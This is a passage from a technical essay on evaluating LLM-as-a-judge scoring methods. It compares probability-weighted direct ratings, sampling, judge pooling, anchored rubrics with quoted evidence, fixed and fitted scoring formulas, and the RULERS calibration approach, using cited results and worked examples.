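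Nearly all of that gain seems to come from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the weighted scores ranked the better response higher 72% of the time. That is 22 points above the 50% credited for ties, which across 17% of the pairs accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points gained. Even on a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs, so a longer scale was no substitute for weighting.

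Weighting also makes a judge's scores more consistent with its own comparisons. A judge may give one response a higher score and then prefer the other when it sees both. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count these conflicts in *TrustJudge*, including cases where two responses get equal scores but the judge prefers one. Their method has the judge rate on a 100-point scale, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and converts the weighted score back to the original scale. The conflict rate fell from 23.32% to 14.89% with Llama-3.1-70B and from 27.95% to 22.60% with GPT-4o. G-Eval's simpler weighting reduced it to 15.77% and 23.18%, so the refinements added little. Some of the drop is automatic, because weighted scores are seldom equal.

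The method can use letters instead of numerals. In *RubricRefine* (2026), judges gave attempts at tool-use tasks letter grades from A to T, and code weighted the letters by their probabilities. On one of two benchmarks, M3ToolEval, this picked better attempts than an unweighted judge, and adding a rubric helped further. Supporters of structured scoring could therefore weight anchors in the same way.

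### Averaging several ratings

Some models do not provide their probabilities, and *RubricRefine* left OpenAI's o3-mini out of the test of weighted scores for this reason. Evaluators can instead ask such a model for several scores and average them. With many samples, the average approaches the probability-weighted score. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so averaging five scores cuts the error of a single score by slightly more than half.

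*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested averaging on BiGGen-Bench, which covers nine kinds of task and has a separate rubric for each item. The study compared one deterministic score, for which the judge always writes its most likely next word, with several ways of combining five sampled scores. The figures are correlations with human scores.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
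|---|---|---|
| One deterministic score | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five samples | 0.647 | 0.625 |
| Median of five samples | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Average of five samples | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The average did best, probably because it can express a 4.5 when the judge is about equally likely to answer 4 or 5. This may also explain why repeated voting helped the Qwen3 judges so little in Yang and colleagues' tests. A majority vote recovers only the judge's most likely answer and discards how likely the other scores were, which an average takes into account.

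The content of the rubric mattered more than the sampling. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.666 to 0.638 without a reference answer, to 0.591 without the scoring criteria, and to 0.487 with neither. But describing only scores 1 and 5 worked as well as describing all five, which suggests that not every level needs its own anchor.

Collecting five ratings need not take much compute if the judge can skip the explanation. When GPT-4o had criteria and a reference answer, its correlation was 0.666 with written reasoning and 0.664 with only a number. Without criteria or a reference answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Written reasoning seems to help mainly when the judge has to infer the standard.

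Reasoning can also undo the benefit of weighting, because after reasoning to a score of 4, a judge puts nearly all its probability on 4. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used weighted scores, leaving out the reasoning improved results in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, it raised Llama-3.1-8B from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

Other research has found benefits from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that thinking models judge more accurately than non-thinking ones. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the gain shrinks as judges get larger. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), dropping the explanation made weaker judges less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly. Asking for only a number therefore looks safest when the judge is strong and the criteria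 are clear.

### Pooling several judges

A weighted score still loses some information, because a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same 3.0 as a judge that is certain of 3. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the full probability distributions from several judges before calculating a score. For each text, a small neural network sets each judge's weight. The method then takes a weighted product of the judges' probabilities, so a score gets a high combined probability only if all the heavily weighted judges give it substantial probability. The network is trained on texts that people have scored, so this version of direct rating also needs human data.

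The six judges were small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, *JudgeMoE* reached an average rank correlation with people of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same judges with equal weights. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, so weighting all the judges equally was worse than using the best one. With six more combinations added, *JudgeMoE* beat the best single judge by an average of 0.039 and was ahead in 12 of 16. Its lead over a simpler pool, which kept the same unequal weights for every text, was only 0.025 and could be due to chance. The evidence for giving weak judges less influence is therefore stronger than the evidence for changing the weights for each text.

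### Choosing the scale

Asking for a number requires choosing a range, and even the choice between familiar ranges affects agreement with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. Agreement between the average human and average model scores, measured by ICC, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

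The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is small for 150 items and did not hold everywhere. On the MT-Bench items, 0–10 did best. *JudgeMoE* also tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, and each was best for at least one of 30 combinations of dataset and model. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but evaluators with some human scores should check it on their own task.

A more serious problem for direct rating is that the LLM judges differed widely on open-ended work. On the 0–5 scale, the LLM panel's reliability on SummEval was only 0.573, against 0.930 for the human panel. On toxicity, it was 0.963, slightly above the human panel's 0.953.

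The human panel was twice as large, which raises its ICC, but this explains only part of the gap, since the standard formula for averaged ratings predicts an ICC of about 0.73 for 12 similar models. One weak judge may also have lowered the model panel's ICC, as Mistral 7B's scores for the same summaries had an ICC of only 0.597 across the three scales. Still, the judges' disagreement cannot simply reflect a vague task, because people agreed well about these summaries.

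### Shared bias

Averaging removes random error but not bias. As an evaluator adds ratings from one judge, the average approaches that judge's expected score, even if that score is far from what people would give. Adding a second judge helps only if its errors differ. On a 0–100 scale, Tiwari's two small judges scored replies an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points higher than people did. The average of the two judges' scores would still be about 16 points too high.

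The value of extra judges depends on how strongly their errors correlate. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten open-weight judges at 3.51 independent ones, and found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

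Defenders of direct rating can answer that this problem isn't specific to numbers, since the nine judges made the same mistakes while choosing labels. Judges that choose anchors could make them too. Defenders can also say that an evaluator can estimate a constant bias from a sample of human scores and subtract it. This works less well when the bias depends on the text. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 higher than human-written ones even where people preferred the human-written ones, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not change that order.

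The defenders also argue that judges go wrong because of poor criteria, whatever form the verdict takes. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested this by giving judges the same six handwritten checks in three forms. The judges passed 95.8% of correct reports both when they answered each check with yes or no and when they scored it from 1 to 5, and 97.9% when they read the checks as one paragraph and gave an overall judgment. With all three forms, they caught every flawed report. With an automatically generated checklist, judges passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports.

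This supports direct rating only when the judge has specific criteria. When the judges were asked for a verdict without criteria, they passed every correct report, but Claude Sonnet also passed every report that had missed a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them. That prompt included no instruction to check whether the report was complete.

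## The case for evidence, anchored categories and a fixed formula

Supporters of structured scoring agree that a capable LLM can recognise good and bad work. They object to letting it choose the score, because nobody can check a score such as 6, and it doesn't show what the judge noticed or how much weight it gave each thing. They would rather ask the LLM questions with checkable answers, such as whether a reply names a date. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes this as asking "whether" instead of "how much".

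One reason for this design is that LLM judges are sensitive to the scoring scale, as Kim and colleagues found in *Same Judgement, Different Scores*. If code assigns the numbers, the judge isn't given the range, and the evaluator can change the range later without affecting any verdict.

Categories also make a judge's mistakes easier to study. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which examines how well LLMs predict people's ratings from their survey comments, points out that classification tasks have a fixed set of labels and a codebook that defines each one. With numerical ratings, the evaluator also has to study the size and direction of the errors, because predicting a 6 when a person gave a 7 is a different kind of mistake from predicting a 3. Some of this difficulty remains when the categories are ordered anchors.

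### From anchors to a score

The evaluator writes the anchors before the judge reads any replies. Each anchor should describe something a reader can point to in the text, such as "names an action and how to take it." "Very helpful" doesn't meet this standard, because two readers could agree on everything the reply contains and still disagree on whether it is very helpful. The simplest anchors are yes and no, which a method called CheckEval uses in its checklists. For HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria.

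The evaluator then freezes the anchors so that the judge reads the same text for every reply. Otherwise, a change in scores could come from a change in the rubric. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, also store a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone edits the frozen rubric.

The judge quotes its evidence before choosing an anchor, because a judge that has already chosen may look for words to justify its choice. Quoting first doesn't rule this out. In *Autorubric*, a software framework for scoring with rubrics, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn that LLMs' explanations are rationalisations after the fact and cannot replace human review.

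Code can check that each quotation really appears in the reply. An exact search rejects a quotation over a single changed apostrophe. *VERDI* (2026) uses a looser rule that accepts a quotation if 80% of its words match the source, and treats a low share of matching quotations as a sign that the verdict is unreliable. But the looser rule would accept "You cannot ask for a refund" as a quotation of "you can ask for a refund", because five of the six words match, even though the meaning is reversed. Neither rule checks whether a real quotation is relevant or whether the judge overlooked a better one.

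The judge then chooses one anchor for each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's software uses a separate call for each criterion to limit the halo effect, and shuffles the order of the options to counter position bias. Each option keeps its numerical value, so shuffling does not affect the calculation.

Code then looks up the value $v_i$ of the chosen anchor for each criterion and combines the values using weights $w_i$:

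$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Rao and Callison-Burch extend this formula with negative weights for faults. The code subtracts the penalties from the total, divides by the positive weights only, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses, which is wrong for some faults. Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, give the example of a rubric that combines accuracy and completeness and then caps the result if the reply is unsafe. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, has a stricter rule that certain faults mean automatic failure, whatever the other ratings are. Its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, must extract evidence and rate each quality from 0 to 3, and the score combines the ratings using documented weights.

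The evaluator also needs a rule for missing evidence. If a reply names no action, the judge has nothing to quote, and that absence justifies the lowest anchor. Code cannot check this verdict, because a judge that overlooked the relevant sentence would also return no quotation. When the judge lacks the information to decide, Rao and Callison-Burch let it answer that it cannot assess the criterion. The evaluator decides in advance whether the code then drops the criterion, gives it zero, gives it partial credit or counts it as failed. Some qualities are too subjective or implicit for any short quotation to prove, and Hong and colleagues lower the confidence of those verdicts or refer them to a person.

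### A worked example

The shop's chatbot replied to the customer whose parcel was late: "Sorry about the delay. Your parcel should arrive soon. If it hasn't come by Friday, you can ask for a refund." Suppose the rubric has three criteria, each with three anchors worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The judge returns quotations and the anchors they match, and code applies the point values and weights.

| Criterion | Quotation | Chosen anchor | Value | Weight |
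|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a usable next step | "you can ask for a refund" | Names an action but not how to take it | 5 | 0.5 |
| Says when the parcel will arrive | "should arrive soon" | Gives only a vague time | 5 | 0.3 |
| Acknowledges the delay | "Sorry about the delay" | Apologises for it | 10 | 0.2 |

The weights add up to 1, so the score is

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6.0$$

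Now suppose the judge mistakenly reasons that the customer knows how to ask for a refund because they are already talking to the shop, and so chooses the top anchor for the first criterion. The score rises from 6.0 to 8.5. If the shop releases replies that score at least 7, this mistake changes the decision. Choosing the middle anchor instead of the top one for the third criterion would lower the score only from 6.0 to 5.0. An error moves the score by the criterion's weight times the difference between the values of the chosen and correct anchors.

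The example shows a drawback of having few categories. A judge that can't decide between the middle and top anchors has to pick one, and here the choice changes the score by 2.5 points. Under direct rating, the same judge could settle on a 7. But if the judge picks the wrong anchor, a reviewer can find the mistake. The reviewer reads the quotation, sees that it doesn't explain how to get the refund, and corrects the choice of anchor, and the code recomputes the score. With an 8 from direct rating, the reviewer would have nothing specific to correct.

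The rule for missing evidence can change the score as much as a wrong anchor can. Suppose the second criterion had instead asked whether the delivery estimate was accurate, and the judge could not see the tracking record. From the same verdicts, dropping the criterion gives (2.5 + 2.0) / 0.7, or about 6.4, while scoring it zero gives 4.5 and giving it half credit gives 6.0.

### What the code guarantees

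A step is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Only part of structured scoring meets this standard.

| Step | Who or what does it | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the anchors | People, sometimes with an LLM's help | No, but the text stays the same once frozen |
| Quote the evidence | Judge | No |
| Check that the quotations exist | Code | Yes |
| Choose an anchor for each criterion | Judge | No |
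| Decide that evidence is missing | Judge | No |
| Apply the rule for missing evidence | Code | Yes |
| Compute the score | Code | Yes |

The fixed formula guarantees that the same categories give the same score, but the judge may still choose different categories next time, or the wrong ones. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) sorts methods for checking LLM output into six levels, using a fixed procedure whose inputs someone still has to judge. Explicit rules for borderline cases raised agreement among LLM raters from a kappa of 0.445 to between 0.77 and 0.84, but their agreement with Yin, who designed the scale, stayed between 0.43 and 0.55.

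If code computes the score, the evaluator can change the weights and recompute old scores without running the judge again. The evaluator can also keep the weights out of the prompt, so that the judge cannot choose categories to reach a predetermined total. Preventing arithmetic mistakes now looks like a weak reason for using code. Chen and colleagues worry that a judge with all the rules in its prompt may skip a check or apply a cap at the wrong point, but this may be rare with recent models. In *Towards Automated Lexicography* (2026), GPT-5.5 assessed dictionary definitions on four criteria and worked out the scores itself. The researchers checked 60 scores by hand, and all of them followed from the assessments, although a sample of 60 cannot exclude an error rate of up to about 5%.

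Chen and colleagues compared three ways of producing a score with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. In the first, the judge gave one overall score. In the other two, it assessed each criterion separately, and code combined the verdicts using either a weighted sum or a fuller set of rules that could include caps. The figures are the percentage of responses whose final score exactly matched a reference score from 1 to 5.

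| Dataset | Overall score | Weighted sum | Fuller rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback–TruthfulQA | 43.0 | 44.3 | 50.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| SummEval (relevance) | 24.1 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| BiGGen | 41.0 | 41.9 | 44.5 |

The weighted sum beat the overall score on all four datasets, though by only about one point on two of them. It did not always rank the responses better. On SummEval, exact matches rose by 9 points, but the rank correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.442 to 0.382. The weighted sum probably corrected the general level of the scores there but lost some information about which summaries were better.

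The last two columns use the same verdicts, so the choice of formula alone changed exact agreement by up to 5.8 points. A fixed formula therefore still needs to be justified. In this experiment, an LLM wrote the fuller rules for each item before seeing the response and wrote them again on every run, so they were fixed only while the code scored that response. The gains also depended on the judge. With GLM-4.7 on HelpSteer2, the fuller rules matched the reference score on 36.1% of responses, compared with 37.1% for a direct rating with a rubric.

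### Why several verdicts can be steadier than one

Supporters also argue that chance errors affect a score less when it combines ten equally weighted verdicts than when it depends on one, because errors across the ten partly cancel.

Suppose a rubric has *k* yes-or-no criteria with equal weights. On reruns, each verdict comes out "met" with probability *q*, and the verdicts on any two criteria have a correlation of *r*. Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, each verdict has a variance of $q(1-q)$. The variance of their sum contains *k* of these terms, plus a covariance of $r\,q(1-q)$ for each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of different criteria. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

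$$\text{Var} = \frac{q(1-q)\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

With *q* = 0.9, a single verdict has a standard deviation of 0.30. The table gives the standard deviation of the average for larger rubrics.

| Number of criteria | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.131 | 0.182 |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.108 | 0.171 |

Ten verdicts cut the noise by more than two thirds if they are independent, but by only about 40% if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, going from 10 to 30 criteria barely reduces the noise further, and even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of 0.16. Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. With the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the worked example, three criteria reduce the noise about as much as 2.6 equally weighted criteria would.

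The argument therefore depends on *r*. The best available comparison comes from panels of judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and 0.33 to 0.39 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If one judge's verdicts on ten criteria were equally correlated, the standard deviation would be 0.16 using the first paper's figure and 0.19 to 0.20 using the second's. But these correlations are between different models' errors, and the rerun noise in one model's verdicts could be more or less correlated. Asking about each criterion in a separate call should lower the correlation, since a misreading in one call cannot carry over to the next.

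Even with a low correlation, the formula doesn't show that ten verdicts are less noisy than a direct rating. It compares them with a single yes-or-no verdict, and direct rating is rarely that coarse. A judge that gives 6 and 7 out of 10 equally often has a standard deviation of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than ten independent verdicts have in the table. Averaging direct ratings from ten calls also removes random noise just as well.

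The formula also leaves out errors that the judge repeats on every run. Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggests that such errors matter. The judge made 85 errors on 130 checklist lines, and five of those lines accounted for 25 of the errors. If the errors had been spread evenly, five lines would have had about three errors in total. The judge graded each answer only once, so the test cannot prove that it would repeat those errors, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the clustering.

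This clustering weakens the statistical argument but supports the practical one, because Zhu could see from the separate verdicts which five lines to rewrite. An overall score from the same judge would have been somewhat too high, with no indication of where the excess came from.

### Behaviourally anchored rating scales

Behavioural anchors come from personnel psychology. In 1963, Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building scales on which head nurses could rate the nurses they supervised. Words such as "conscientious" meant different things to different supervisors, so Smith and Kendall asked head nurses to describe examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each quality. A second group sorted the unlabelled examples back into the qualities, and Smith and Kendall dropped any that people sorted differently. Other nurses then rated how good or bad the remaining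 behaviours were, and each example's average rating set its place on the scale.

The result was a behaviourally anchored rating scale, or BARS. It resembles structured scoring because each description had a number before any supervisor used the scale. The sorting test would also suit an LLM judge's anchors. If people who did not write the anchors cannot match examples to them, the judge's choices will be hard to defend.

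Psychologists expected these scales to reduce errors supervisors make, such as leniency and the halo effect. According to the National Academies' *Pay for Performance* (1991), until about 1980 research on performance appraisal mostly treated appraisals like tests and concentrated on reducing rating errors. The gains from anchors were modest. *An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) compared BARS with unanchored scales for the same qualities, and with scales for qualities the researchers had chosen themselves. Raters were lenient on all three.

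In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings*, 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on three similar kinds of scale. The anchored scales did better on three of the four measures (leniency, halo, agreement between raters and how well the ratings separated the subordinates), but the differences were small.

Reviews were no more encouraging. In 1975 Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis found little support for the claim that BARS were better than simpler scales, and in 1980 Landy and Farr called for a halt to research comparing formats. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* concludes from such studies that changing the scale had not been particularly useful, while training the raters had reduced common errors. Some later comparisons favoured anchored scales more clearly. Researchers also came to doubt the older measures of halo,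 because nobody knew how well the employees had performed. Overall, the human evidence gives no reason to expect a large improvement from anchors alone, though it does not show that they are useless.

This evidence may not carry over from supervisors to LLM judges. A judge has no working relationship with whoever wrote the reply and no reason to avoid an awkward conversation, so it lacks one source of human leniency. It also reads every anchor each time, which a busy supervisor may not do.

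*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-4o used five-point BARS to rate what surgeons said to trainees during operations. On 30 comments, two runs of GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly, with a QWK of 0.92 to 1.00 depending on the criterion. GPT-4o's agreement with the average of two human raters was 0.54 to 0.79, and the two humans' agreement with each other was 0.44 to 0.79. These are good results for so small a sample, but the anchors may not explain them, because the study did not test a scale without anchors. GPT-4o also gave the ratings as numbers, so evaluators can use anchors without adopting the rest of structured scoring.

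The nearest equivalent of rater training for an LLM judge is including scored examples in the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met yes-or-no criteria. Five examples raised its accuracy over 819 decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%, fixing 54 errors but introducing 32 new ones. An older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%. As with human raters, training seems to matter at least as much as the form of the question.

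### Letting a formula combine the judgments

Research on people gives stronger support for using a formula to combine the verdicts. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl separated collecting information from combining it into a prediction, two tasks that experts usually do together. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

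Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that the formula does not need the best weights. In the examples he reviewed, equal weights predicted better than the experts, and random weights also did on average, as long as each had the right sign. Dawes concluded that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it.

One of his examples closely resembles structured scoring. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy and rated overall severity. The overall ratings were virtually useless for predicting survival time, but a formula based on the doctors' own codings did predict it. The doctors had seen the relevant features but could not combine them reliably. An LLM judge that quotes the right passages but gives a poor overall score would have the same problem, and a formula would have the same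 advantage.

The comparison has limits. Einhorn estimated the weights from patients' survival times, so his result supports fitted mappings more directly than fixed ones. Dawes's findings on equal weights are better evidence for a fixed formula, but they apply best when the criteria tend to agree. If one reply is accurate but rude and another is polite but wrong, which one scores higher depends on the weights. Meehl's experts and formulas predicted events that researchers could later check, but a score for a chatbot's reply often has no such outcome to check it against. In those cases, the weights reflect what the evaluator values. The experts in these studies were also people, and an LLM may combine information more consistently than a person does.

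Meehl himself described the main exception. A formula might correctly predict that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The advice to have the bank reverse the payment is a similar case, because a formula without a penalty for harmful advice cannot account for the harm.

The judge can flag replies that the rubric does not fit, and a person can decide those cases. The fixed formula still applies to all other replies, but this works only if the judge flags the right ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Evaluators would need to compare an LLM judge's flags with the cases that people consider exceptional to check whether it also finds too many.

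## The case for fitting the formula to human scores

The formula can give a score that people would disagree with even when the judge chooses every anchor correctly. In the parcel example, the middle anchor for a usable next step is worth 5 points only because the evaluator put it halfway between 0 and 10. The shop's supervisors might think that a refund is of little use to a customer who doesn't know how to claim it, and give that anchor 2 points. The reply would then score 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.5 instead of 6.0. Better quotations would not remove this difference, because the judge already chose the right anchors.

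A fitted mapping can learn such a value from texts that people have scored. If people reserve the top score for exceptional work, or let one serious fault lower the whole score, a flexible formula can learn that too. It can also correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

### How RULERS works

Hong and colleagues' RULERS is the most complete version of this approach. Only the last of its three stages uses human scores.

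In the first stage of RULERS, an LLM turns a human rubric into a set of traits, anchors, evidence rules and checklist items, which then stays fixed. For one set of school essays, the LLM split a rubric with a single scale from 1 to 6 into four traits (claim, evidence, organisation and language) and wrote 20 checklist items.

In the second stage, the judge reads the essay as numbered sentences and paragraphs. It scores each checklist item 0 if the quality is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The kind of evidence depends on the item. The item "States a clear position" needs a quotation from one sentence, while an item about the order of the arguments needs a passage from a paragraph. For overall flow, the judge writes a short diagnosis and supports it with quotations. Code checks the quotations against the essay.

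Code then averages the decisions for each trait. If trait *k* has $|C_k|$ items and $d_j$ is the decision on item *j*, the average as a share of the maximum is

$$\mu_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in C_k} d_j}{2\,|C_k|}$$

Suppose a trait has four items and the judge's decisions are 2, 1, 0 and 2. They add up to 5 out of a possible 8, so $\mu_k$ is 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to a trait score of 4. If the judge had chosen 2 for the second item, the trait score would have been 5.

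So far the mapping is fixed. In the third stage, RULERS fits a formula that predicts the human score from the trait scores and a few other signals, using 200 human-scored texts in the main experiments. The formula includes each input, its square and the product of every pair of inputs. The products let it learn, for instance, that good organisation counts for less when the claim is weak. The fitting method is ridge regression, which chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

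$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the human score for text *i* and $x_i$ contains its inputs, squares and products. The second term penalises large weights, so that the formula does not follow every quirk of a small sample.

The predictions may still bunch together more than human scores do, so a final step matches their distribution to that of the human scores. If an essay's prediction is higher than 60% of the predictions for the 200 scored texts, the essay receives the human score at the 60th percentile. This keeps the predictions in the same order and changes only how far apart they are.

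Hong and colleagues work through one essay that a person had scored 4. Its trait scores were 4, 4, 3 and 3, an average of 3.5, and the fitted formula also gave it a 4. The formula had eight inputs: the four trait scores, the essay's length, the judge's confidence, its uncertainty and a marker for ties. Adding their squares and products brings the total to 44 terms, which is a lot to estimate from 200 essays even with the penalty. The formula did not use the number of failed quotations, so the evidence check could affect this score only through the judge's decisions and confidence.

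### Results on four datasets

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on school essays (ASAP 2.0), summaries (SummHF), essays by learners of English (DREsS) and short texts generated from structured data (WebNLG). The table shows four judges' agreement with human scores (QWK), first with direct rating and then with RULERS.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
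| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.712 | 0.197 → 0.683 | 0.480 → 0.718 |
| SummHF | 0.328 → 0.398 | 0.167 → 0.415 | 0.121 → 0.206 | 0.426 → 0.445 |
| DREsS | 0.240 → 0.529 | 0.284 → 0.537 | 0.249 → 0.557 | 0.297 → 0.537 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 → 0.614 | 0.500 → 0.627 | 0.415 → 0.590 | 0.645 → 0.650 |

RULERS beat direct rating in all 16 combinations of dataset and judge, although its lead on WebNLG with Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the standard error. Its gains on the two essay datasets were large. All four judges are old models, and a current model's direct ratings might leave less room for improvement.

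The study also tested three structured methods without fitting. CheckEval answers checklist questions, MTS scores each trait separately, and AutoScore first extracts the parts of the text that the rubric mentions. Structure alone helped little, with the three methods beating direct rating in only 24 of 48 comparisons (MTS in 11 of 16, CheckEval in 9 and AutoScore in 4). These counts are approximate because on SummHF the paper lists identical values for the two Llama judges with both MTS and AutoScore, which looks like a copying error.

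AutoScore's poor results conflict with those in its original paper. *AutoSCORE* (2025) found that extracting components before scoring was consistently better than scoring directly. Its tests included short science answers, where the judge may only have to count key elements. An essay's organisation is much harder to break into countable parts, which may explain the difference.

### How much of the gain comes from calibration

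RULERS had an advantage over these methods because only RULERS used human scores. Hong and colleagues therefore applied the same regression and distribution matching to the other methods' final scores, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 200 scored texts.

| Dataset | Direct rating | Direct rating, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
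| SummHF | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| DREsS | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| WebNLG | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Calibration accounts for about a third of the improvement from direct rating to RULERS on the essays, and more than half on SummHF and WebNLG. But it does not always help. On ASAP 2.0, calibration lowered MTS from 0.557 to 0.496.

The remaining gap between calibrated direct rating and RULERS is harder to interpret because the two methods used different information. Calibration used only one score per text, so it could stretch or shift the scale but could not separate two essays that the judge had both scored 3. RULERS used four trait scores and, in the worked example, the length of the essay. Longer school essays often get higher human scores, so length could account for part of the 0.17 gap on ASAP 2.0. The four judges' direct ratings there had a QWK between 0.197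 and 0.480, but with RULERS all four were between 0.683 and 0.718. The results might be this close if much of the formula's accuracy came from something other than the judge, such as essay length. A fairer control would also use essay length when calibrating the direct ratings.

RULERS also needs more human scores than a simpler correction does, because its formula has 44 terms to fit instead of one input. On ASAP 2.0, calibrated direct rating had a QWK of 0.541 with both 50 and 200 scored essays. On SummHF, RULERS rose from 0.281 with 50 scored texts to 0.339 with 100 and 0.398 with 200. Calibrated direct rating did better than RULERS on SummHF with 100 scored texts, at 0.374. On WebNLG, calibrated CheckEval beat RULERS by 0.606 to 0.582 with 50 scored texts.

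RULERS also takes more computation than direct rating. GPT-4o-mini used about 4,800 tokens per ASAP 2.0 essay, compared with about 1,400 for direct rating.

### Which parts of RULERS matter

To find out, Hong and colleagues removed one part at a time, again with GPT-4o-mini. The table gives QWK and its standard error.

| Version | ASAP 2.0 | SummHF | DREsS | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RULERS | 0.708 ± 0.006 | 0.398 ± 0.031 | 0.529 ± 0.020 | 0.614 ± 0.029 |
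| Without the frozen rubric | 0.677 ± 0.045 | 0.341 ± 0.031 | 0.506 ± 0.023 | 0.548 ± 0.041 |
| Without evidence | 0.683 ± 0.041 | 0.374 ± 0.026 | 0.509 ± 0.022 | 0.561 ± 0.032 |
| Without distribution matching | 0.657 ± 0.060 | 0.340 ± 0.021 | 0.491 ± 0.023 | 0.504 ± 0.019 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that all three parts contribute, but their results only weakly support the contribution of evidence. Removing the quotations and their verification lowered QWK by 0.02 on three datasets and by 0.05 on WebNLG. If the errors of the two versions are independent, none of these drops is larger than about 1.2 standard errors. QWK fell on all four datasets, so evidence may have a small benefit, but most of the accuracy remains without it. Quotations also let a person check a verdict, a benefit that QWK does not measure.

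The only clear drop came from removing distribution matching on WebNLG, and even that version kept a fitted mapping, the ridge regression. No version simply averaged the trait scores and rounded the result. RULERS therefore shows that a fitted formula can work well, but not that a fixed formula would have done worse with the same verdicts. The closest test of a fixed formula is by Chen and colleagues, whose weighted sum used no human scores and still matched more reference scores than direct rating did.

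### Correcting the level without improving the order

Evaluators can also fit a formula to an ordinary judge's output, without a checklist. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, had a judge write an explanation and a score as usual. They converted the explanation into a list of numbers $\phi(e)$ that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and predicted the human score from the embedding and the judge's score $b$:

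$$f(e, b) = \theta^\top \phi(e) + w b + c$$

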